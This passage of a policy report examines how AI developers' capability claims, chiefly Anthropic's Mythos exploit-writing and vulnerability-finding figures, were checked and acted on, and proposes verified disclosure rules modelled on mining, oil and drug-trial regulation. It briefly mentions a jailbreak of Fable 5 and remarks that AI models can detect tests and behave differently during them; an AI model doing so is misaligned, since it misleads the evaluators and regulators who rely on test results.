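The most damaging criticism concerned a test on Mozilla's Firefox web browser. Anthropic gave Mythos 50 groups of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in an old version of the browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks. Mythos succeeded in 181 of 250 attempts (72.4%). Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts at a similar task.

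*The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, objected that Anthropic had tested a stand-in for part of Firefox rather than the full browser. The test also left out Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that stops a malicious web page from reaching the rest of the computer. Almost every success relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had already fixed. When Anthropic removed those two flaws from the test, the success rate fell to 4.4%.

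Both objections are correct, and both came from Anthropic's own documents. But Carlini and colleagues gave the figure of 181 in their main text and mentioned the missing sandbox only in a footnote. Only the system card reported the effect of removing the two flaws. A banker or minister who had heard about 181 successful attacks on Firefox would have badly misunderstood the result. Anthropic said Mythos had defeated a browser's sandbox in a separate case, but it published only hashes for its unpatched browser attacks.

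Mozilla provided better evidence. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reported that the model had found 271 flaws that Mozilla fixed in a single release, Firefox 150. Mozilla rated 180 of them as high severity and published a dozen bug reports so that outsiders could judge the quality of the findings. Some of the flaws were in Firefox's sandbox. The report also answered flyingpenguin's complaint, which was fair in April, that none of Anthropic's partners had confirmed a specific finding.

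Mozilla's account only partly supports the claims made for Mythos. An attacker would usually need to combine several flaws to take over Firefox, and Mozilla doesn't normally check whether a flaw can be used in a real attack. It also found in its logs that the browser's other defences had stopped many of the model's attempts. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, but it was also using several models and had built better software for directing them. The monthly figure had already reached 60 to 70 in February and March, before Mozilla had used Mythos at scale.

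### Thousands of flaws, few fixes

On 22 May Anthropic published an update, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), which reported that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mythos had flagged 6,202 flaws as serious in open-source software alone. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of these and found that 1,587 were real, of which 1,094 were serious. At that rate, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would be real and serious, so "thousands" was a reasonable estimate, but it would be too high if the reviewers had started with the most promising reports.

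The model's severity ratings looked less reliable as the reviewers became more independent of Anthropic:

| Who checked | What they checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors for Anthropic, by April | 198 reports | 89% had exactly the right severity |
| Mostly outside security firms, by May | 1,752 flaws that Mythos rated serious | 62.4% were real and serious |
| The software's maintainers, by about September | Flaws that both they and Claude had rated | Claude rated 91.5% serious, the maintainers 51.3% |

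The three checks measured slightly different things, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable. Maintainers may also underrate flaws in their own software. Even so, anyone who relied on the 89% figure in April would have expected more of the ratings to hold up.

The figures in the last row come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. He compared Anthropic's claims with the company's public ledger and found that developers had fixed only 202 of 26,153 findings after almost five months. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 fixes, and Garrity could not explain the difference. Of five flaws reported in curl, a well-known project, one was a real vulnerability, one was a harmless bug and three were false alarms.

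The ledger was roughly consistent with Anthropic's claim that 91.4% of reviewed findings were real. Of its 2,736 entries, 247 (9%) were withdrawn or duplicate findings, close to the 8.6% that the claim implies. Garrity also doubted this claim, because the ledger listed more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. More than 2,000 other findings were still waiting for a fix, so nobody could calculate a final rate.

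By the time of Anthropic's May update, maintainers of open-source software had patched only 75 of the roughly 530 serious flaws that the company had reported. This doesn't show that the flaws were imaginary, since most maintainers are volunteers, some had asked Anthropic to slow down, and it was still early in the 90 days they normally get. But the low number does undercut the promise that giving defenders early access would quickly make software safer.

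### What changed US policy

*Anthropic's Mythos* (Kutler and Weldon, 2026) describes a US administration that had given up its hands-off approach to AI by early July. The administration had signed new testing agreements with developers in May, issued an executive order on frontier models in June, and briefly forced Claude Fable 5 off the market.

The Mythos announcement appears to have influenced when officials acted and what they worried about. In a speech on 1 May, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, discussed the model by name and said regulators would consider how to supervise banks in response to it and similar tools. The June order defined the models it covered solely by their cyber capability, the danger Anthropic had emphasised. An order prompted by general concern about AI would probably have included biological weapons too.

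UK AISI's evaluation had a clear effect in Britain, where ministers and regulators cited it. Its effect in the US is harder to detect, because Bessent and Powell had acted before it was public and the US government could ask CAISI for its own tests. The British results may still have made the warning harder to dismiss as marketing, since UK AISI was not trying to raise money from investors.

Other pressures determined much of the policy's content. The May agreements extended an existing testing programme, and concern about competition with China helped shorten the review period in the June order. OpenAI was also expanding its own restricted programme for cyber defenders in mid-April. GPT-5.5 matched the first version of Mythos so soon that officials would probably have faced the same decisions by the summer even if Anthropic had said nothing.

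The discovery of a jailbreak led more directly to the order to withdraw Fable 5. According to Kutler and Weldon, the order was an export control that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from using Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. The government allowed some trusted partners to regain access on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

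Anthropic had contributed to the alarm. On 22 May it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to stop people from misusing models like Mythos. Less than three weeks later it released Fable 5 to the public. It may have finished better safeguards by then, but officials who had taken the May statement seriously had good reason to react strongly when someone bypassed those safeguards.

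### Were officials right to act so soon?

How much evidence officials need depends on what they plan to do. Suppose warning the banks costs $1 million and would prevent $100 million of losses if the developer's claim is true. The warning is worthwhile if the claim has more than a 1% chance of being true. An action that costs $50 million and prevents the same losses is worthwhile only if the chance is above 50%.

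By this standard, Bessent and Powell were right to call the meeting. It took a few hours, and the attendees were already in Washington. Anthropic could cite as evidence for its claim flaws that had been fixed, and some independent experts thought caution was right. The developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* on the day of the announcement that restricting the model sounded necessary to him.

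Waiting would also have left defenders less time to fix flaws. According to Anthropic's May update, developers took two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw that Mythos had found. If rivals were about six weeks behind, defenders had time for only about three rounds of fixes before similar models became more widely available. Waiting until 15 April for UK AISI's results would have taken up more than half the time for the first round.

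A false alarm would have done harm beyond the meeting. Official concern made the model look powerful just before Anthropic raised $65 billion in late May, whatever Anthropic's motives for the warning. Officials also alarmed many banks that had no access to the model. Bowman said banks of all sizes were concerned about this, and at the end of May the governor of the Bank of England, Andrew Bailey, said British banks had still not worked out how to get access. On 2 June Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it would admit about 150 more organisations. Until then, the banks left out could at least search their software with models already on sale, as Carlini and colleagues had recommended.

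Kendall and Jarvis also had good reason to write when they did, since they had an independent evaluation and were asking for cheap precautions. But they should have added a sentence saying that the evaluation included no defenders. This would have helped businesses with strong defences judge their risk more accurately without weakening the case for better security.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 is much harder to justify on the April evidence. Every customer lost access for more than two weeks, and neither Anthropic's announcement nor UK AISI's evaluation could show how much danger the jailbreak had created, because Fable 5 was a different, more restricted model than the one they described. Officials needed a test of what the jailbreak let people do and whether they could already do it with models still on sale.

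## Proposals for verified capability disclosure

Long before AI, investors bought shares in mining, oil and drug companies based on claims they couldn't check, such as how much gold was in the ground, how much oil could be pumped, or whether a treatment worked. All three industries now have rules about the evidence behind such claims, and parts of those rules could work for AI.

### Mining after Bre-X

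In the mid-1990s a small Canadian company, Bre-X Minerals, announced a gold deposit at Busang in Indonesia that it eventually estimated at about 71 million ounces. At their peak, its shares were worth roughly C$6 billion. In 1997 Freeport-McMoRan, an American company that planned to help develop the mine, drilled its own holes next to Bre-X's and found almost no gold. Someone had been adding gold to the crushed rock before it went to the laboratory. An outside engineering firm had calculated resource estimates for Busang, but it used figures that Bre-X supplied. Bre-X had also crushed nearly all of each drill core instead of keeping half, so little was left to recheck.

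Canada's securities regulators responded with National Instrument 43-101, in force since 2001. A company that publishes an estimate must sort it into defined categories, and a "qualified person", usually a licensed geologist or engineer, must prepare or approve it. The US took much longer. According to Hogan Lovells' *SEC overhauls mining property disclosure regime* (2019), guidance from 1982 remained in place until January 2021, when a new part of Regulation S-K, known as S-K 1300, replaced it. These are its categories, from the weakest evidence to the strongest:

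| Category | What it means |
|---|---|
| Exploration target | A range for ground the company hasn't explored enough to make an estimate |
| Inferred resource | An estimate from limited sampling |
| Indicated resource | An estimate good enough to start planning a mine |
| Measured resource | An estimate with the highest geological confidence |
| Probable reserve | Rock that a detailed study shows the company can mine profitably |
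| Proven reserve | The same, with a high degree of confidence |

The rule, in the eCFR's *Qualified person, technical report summary, and technical studies*, requires the qualified person to sign and date a report on each important property. The company must file the report when it first publishes an estimate and again when the estimate changes materially. The qualified person can rely on specialists but can't disclaim responsibility for their work, and is liable for material misstatements and omissions, as Awuah-Offei (2023) points out. The qualified person can be an employee of the company if the company discloses this.

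SEC staff have applied the rule strictly. In letters quoted by Missouri University of Science and Technology (2025), they told mining companies to remove figures that were not backed by a qualified person's report.

A qualified person's signature wouldn't necessarily have stopped the Bre-X fraud, because someone who worked only from the company's spreadsheets would have repeated the false figures in good faith. But personal liability would have given them a strong reason to ask for the missing half of the drill cores.

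### Oil reserves and drug trials

Under the SEC's oil and gas rules, a company that estimates its reserves statistically must have at least a 90% chance of recovering at least the amount it calls "proved". For proved and probable reserves together, the chance must be at least 50%. In 2004 Shell admitted that 3.9 billion barrels, about a fifth of its proved reserves, didn't meet the definition. It paid the SEC a $120 million penalty without anyone having to show that the oil wasn't there.

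AI developers could make forecasts in the same form, giving one date they are 50% sure of and another they are 90% sure of. A developer that published 20 forecasts at 90% should see about 18 come true. If only ten did, investors would know how much to discount the developer's next forecast.

Drug companies' main temptation has been to publish their successful trials and leave the rest unpublished. US law now requires them to register most trials around the time the first patient enrols, including the outcome they plan to measure, and to post the results, usually within a year of finishing. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large, publicly funded trials of treatments for heart disease. Of 30 trials published before 2000, when registration became common, 17 found a benefit. Only two of the 25 published later did. Other changes in how researchers run trials may explain some of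 this large difference.

A register of AI tests could show whether a developer's ten published scores were the best of 12 or the best of 200. It would be easier to cheat than a register of drug trials, because a developer can privately run a benchmark in a weekend, see the score and then register the test, while a drug company can't secretly rehearse a trial on thousands of patients. Registration would therefore work best when an outsider holds the test questions.

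Registration also needs enforcement. In 2020, Nicholas DeVito and colleagues found that only 41% of about 4,200 clinical trials due to report results under the US law had done so on time.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Mining companies and AI developers both control access to what they describe, and both raise money years before outsiders learn whether the description was right. But an ore body stays in place, so Freeport-McMoRan could check Bre-X's results by drilling a few metres from its holes. Anthropic, by contrast, released three versions of Fable in five months. That is one about every 11 weeks, the same time METR spent reviewing the company's research. An equally thorough report on one version of Fable would have been ready just as the next version replaced it.

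Gold is also easier to measure than AI capability. An ounce is the same everywhere and has a market price, whereas a point on SWE-bench Verified lost much of its meaning within 18 months. AI models can also detect a test and behave differently during it.

The role of qualified person is also hard to copy in AI evaluation. Canada relies on professional licensing to establish basic competence, according to Blakes' *CSA Proposes Amendments to Modernize and Streamline Canada's Mining Disclosure Standards*. Australia's mining code requires membership of a recognised professional body and at least five years' experience with the type of deposit, according to JORC's *Competent Persons*. AI evaluation has no comparable licence, and nobody has five years' experience testing the kind of agents that developers sold in 2026.

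Mining has a smaller version of this problem with rare earths, because few geologists know the unusual deposits where they occur. CIM's *Standards for Qualified Persons* quotes guidance that experts should be satisfied they could "face their peers" and demonstrate competence. AI evaluators could adopt that test now, but it would be weak until a professional body could expel people who failed it.

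### The Investor Advisory Committee's recommendation

On 4 December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended guidance on AI disclosure. The SEC's *Minutes of the Meeting on December 4, 2025* (2025) record 14 votes in favour, two against and two abstentions. According to Crowell & Moring's *Investor Advisory Committee Recommends SEC Disclosure Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), companies would define what they mean by AI, say whether the board oversees it, and report any material effects of AI on their operations and customers. The committee wanted to add these disclosures to existing items of Regulation S-K and give companies up to a year to prepare.

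The committee cited figures showing that 60% of S&P 500 companies regarded AI as a material risk, while 40% made AI-related disclosures and 15% disclosed how their boards oversaw AI. The first two figures are hard to reconcile, since a material risk normally belongs in the annual report. The 40% figure may cover only the more detailed disclosures.

Investors would have learned more about how ordinary companies use AI, but the recommendation would have done little to verify a developer's capability claims. A developer could have followed all of it without revealing which harness produced a score or how many attempts the model had.

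That afternoon, Atkins (2025) rejected the idea in *Remarks At The Investor Advisory Committee Meeting*, arguing that the SEC's existing rules had lasted because they depended on materiality "rather than on ever-expanding checklists". Hester Peirce, another commissioner, questioned whether disclosures should "force conformity" when industries use AI so differently. Caroline Crenshaw, the only Democrat on the commission, called the recommendation "very helpful", but she was about to leave the SEC. In October 2026, EconoTimes noted that the recommendation still hadn't become a rule.

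The SEC has mostly been moving away from verified capability disclosure. In May 2026 it proposed letting more companies use reduced disclosure, along with a five-year "on-ramp" for new listings, according to Venable's *SEC Proposes Public Company Reporting Reform* (2026). In November President Trump said the agency planned to make companies use the term "super intelligence", according to Bloomberg's *Trump Says SEC Plans to Mandate Use of 'Super Intelligence' Term* (2026). If that term replaced "AI" in filings, companies would use it even for simple tools such as spam filters, which would make them sound transformative.

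Others have suggested less demanding ways to use securities law. *Is the SEC Ready for the AI IPO Era?*, from the Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts, proposes that the SEC start with staff guidance and add rules later, as it did for cybersecurity. Companies would find this easier to adapt to, but the SEC did not issue its cybersecurity rules until 2023, 12 years after its first guidance.

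*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes focusing disclosure on AI's effects on a company's operations, customers and results instead of "an abstract AI capability". Investors understand those effects better than benchmark scores, but the effects often appear only after investors have paid for the capability.

### Audits and an industry watchdog

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed independent audits. These would help investors if prospectuses quoted the audits' conclusions and assurance levels, but most claims about ordinary performance would still need a separate test.

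Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the nonprofit body that inspects the accountants of listed US companies. The new body could withdraw an AI auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They suggest creating demand for audits by requiring them in government contracts. The SEC's petition list includes a related request, from October 2026, for independent assurance of "material digital platform metrics". Anyone can file a petition, however, so this doesn't mean the agency is interested.

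*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, July 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped draft a plan for an independent body to vet AI models. The body would report to the SEC, much as the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) does, which oversees brokers and is funded by their industry. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had published a similar plan for a body with a board of technical experts and funding from developers. Trump had not yet reviewed the government's plan, and the SEC's role was still undecided.

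Both plans were about safety, but a watchdog under the SEC would also link model testing to the punishment of misleading statements. After testing a model, it could tell the SEC if the company's prospectus described the model wrongly.

Claims about AI speeding up AI research would still be hard to verify, because much of the evidence comes from a developer's daily work rather than a test. In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that developers disclose how they use AI to build new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

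### A second prospectus

Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University's Fletcher School, thinks a prospectus is the wrong document for disclosing many of AI's risks. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) notes that Anthropic described how harms might affect its shareholders rather than everyone else. He wants the company to file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement".

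Chakravorti and Oxfam have built a register of 103 AI risks from court cases, investigations and other records. He suggests comparing it with the prospectus. Some of his examples, such as a fraud-detection algorithm in the Netherlands that wrongly flagged people, have little to do with Anthropic. A company's own statement would need to separate the harm its products had caused from harm across the whole industry.

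The statement's part about workers is the most relevant to capability claims. It would cover who checks the AI's output and whether they have enough time, records and authority to overrule it. Suppose an analyst takes an hour to write a report. A model can draft it in seconds, but she needs 40 minutes to check the draft. The developer could truthfully advertise a report in seconds, but the analyst would save only 20 minutes.

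Anthropic could adopt Chakravorti's proposal without a new law. As a Delaware public benefit corporation, it already has to report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. Its lawyers might object, since the prospectus warns that the company's public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation".

### The Microsoft and OpenAI panel

Companies can also agree by contract on who will judge a capability claim. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, it got rights to technology that fell short of artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, a standard that is hard to test. Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that a 2023 agreement reportedly defined AGI instead as a system able to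 generate about $100 billion in profits for early investors.

In October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. If the panel agreed, OpenAI could stop sharing revenue with Microsoft. Microsoft would also lose some exclusive rights and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, access that would otherwise last until 2030. These terms gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny it, so a neutral judge made sense. The announcement didn't say who would sit on the panel or what evidence it would use.

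The panel no longer seems to matter much. Under an amendment that Microsoft (2026) announced in April, OpenAI will share revenue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead. Neither AGI nor the panel appears in the April announcement, so the panel may still formally exist, but the main payments no longer depend on it.

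Two companies with billions of dollars at stake and excellent lawyers chose a date and a cap instead of an expert judgment about AGI, which is a bad sign for any scheme that depends on certifying something so broad. Narrower contracts look more promising. For example, a hospital could agree to pay a developer a bonus only if a named tester found that its system correctly read at least 95% of 1,000 unseen scans. Investors would also benefit if the developer had to disclose whether it had earned the bonus.

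### A specimen disclosure

The example below combines the parts of these schemes that seem most useful for AI. The product, Lexa 3.2, and all its results are invented.

| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Claim | Lexa 3.2 correctly completes 68% of legal research tasks that take a lawyer about two hours |
| Grade of evidence | Independently tested. The other grades are forecast, company-tested, and proven in customers' use |
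| Model version | The version on sale since 14 September 2026, with customers' filters on. The evaluator can still use a frozen copy |
| Test | 400 unpublished tasks by practising lawyers, which the developer has not seen |
| Setup | The standard product and its case-law search tool, at an average cost of $11 a task |
| Attempts | Three per task. Average success 68%; at least one success on 81% of tasks; three successes on 52% |
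| Marking | Two lawyers marked each answer. Refusals counted as failures |
| Who ran it | A named evaluator, who signed the full report. The developer paid a fixed fee, and the evaluator owns none of its shares |
| Unfavourable results | 40% on tax law; at least one invented citation in 5% of answers; 59% on the only other legal test the developer ran |
| Withheld | The questions, so that nobody can train on them. The evaluator will show them to the SEC |
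| Expiry | 14 March 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the model, filters or search tool, or if the questions leak |

Without the line on attempts, the developer could have advertised 81%, and a law firm that needed the same correct answer every time would not have known that the system achieved this on 52% of tasks. A reader can also work out from the 400 tasks that the 68% is uncertain by up to about five percentage points either way, so a rival's 71% might not reflect better performance.

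If investors sued two years later, an expert could rerun the test on the frozen copy of the model that the claim described, just as an expert could have retested Bre-X's samples if the company had kept half of each core. After the expiry date, the developer could still sell Lexa but could not present the 68% figure as current.

The SEC could require this sheet only when a company reports a measured capability in a filing or investor presentation. This copies the approach of the SEC's mining staff, who tell companies to support a figure or remove it.

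The weakness is that some developers would remove the figure. They could instead write that Lexa is "transforming legal research", which courts would probably treat as puffery. The grades might limit this, because investors would start to ask why a company with a famous model had only forecasts to show them. Requiring every large developer to run certain tests would do more to stop developers from leaving out results, but someone would have to keep choosing new tests.

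### Objections to verified disclosure

Atkins would probably call the specimen another checklist. In March 2026 he warned that too many required items can produce "a morass of information", according to Gunderson Dettmer's *SEC Chair Outlines AI Vision in First Dedicated Address*. But materiality only determines whether a company has to mention a result, not how to count attempts or refusals. For mining and oil, the SEC already supplements its general rules with detailed ones on measurement. Atkins has a better argument about timing. A rule written in 2024 around SWE-bench Verified would have been out of date by 2026, so the specimen specifies what to report about a test but not which test to use.

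Trade secrets are a more serious problem for AI than for mining. A mining company can publish the location of its gold because it holds the rights to dig there, but an AI developer may have no legal way to stop rivals from copying a good training method. Little in the specimen would help rivals copy one, since it describes the finished product and the test. Claims about how much AI has sped up a developer's own research are harder to support with public evidence, as Anthropic's redactions showed. The fairest solution may be to allow such claims but give them a low grade if outsiders can't see the evidence.

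Some results are dangerous to publish. A developer can't list thousands of unpatched software flaws to prove that its model found them. It could instead give the full list to CAISI and publish the number of flaws CAISI confirmed, along with a cryptographic hash of the list. Once the flaws were fixed, the developer could release the list and anyone could check it against the hash. Investors would have to rely on a government agency's count for a few months, which is still better than relying on the seller's.

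Any required form attracts boilerplate. S-K 1300 requires companies to attach the same four warnings to every exploration target, including one that the range is "conceptual in nature", and regular readers presumably skip them. Fields that require a number are harder to fill with boilerplate. Canadian regulators have proposed banning disclaimers about technical information in mining disclosures, according to Mondaq's *New Era for Mining Disclosure in Canada*. A similar ban would stop an AI evaluator from signing a report and then denying responsibility for it.

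Evaluators who depend on developers for income may be lenient. The mining industry accepts this conflict of interest, and even lets employees serve as qualified persons, because qualified persons risk losing their licence and their own money. CIM Magazine's *Is your experience relevant* describes regulators' sanctions against people who approved disclosures outside their expertise.

AI evaluators are not licensed, so no one can discipline them by revoking a licence. It would therefore be better if someone other than the developer chose and paid them. A 0.1% levy on Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have raised $16.8 million, enough for more than 300 ARC-AGI-3 runs at the highest price ARC Prize paid for GPT-6 Astra. Such a scheme would run short of skilled people long before it ran short of money.

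The SEC would also need some of those people. It already employs mining and petroleum engineers to question companies' estimates, so adding a small team of AI evaluators would not be a radical change. The team could ask why a setup changed between two filings, or request the frozen copy when a number looked wrong, without having to test every model.

Hassabis instead proposes putting the expertise in an industry-funded body. The law professor Kevin Frazier agrees that existing government systems are poorly suited to detecting the risks of frontier models, but he asks whether a FINRA for AI would be constitutional (Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026). The usual problem is that Congress can't give government power to a private body unless an agency is in charge of that body.

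In *Financial Crises Teach Us...*, Steele (2026) argues from the history of finance that industry bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Checking whether a published score matches its test logs is a very narrow task, so an industry body could reasonably do it. The SEC would still need enough technical staff of its own to notice if the body stopped finding mistakes.
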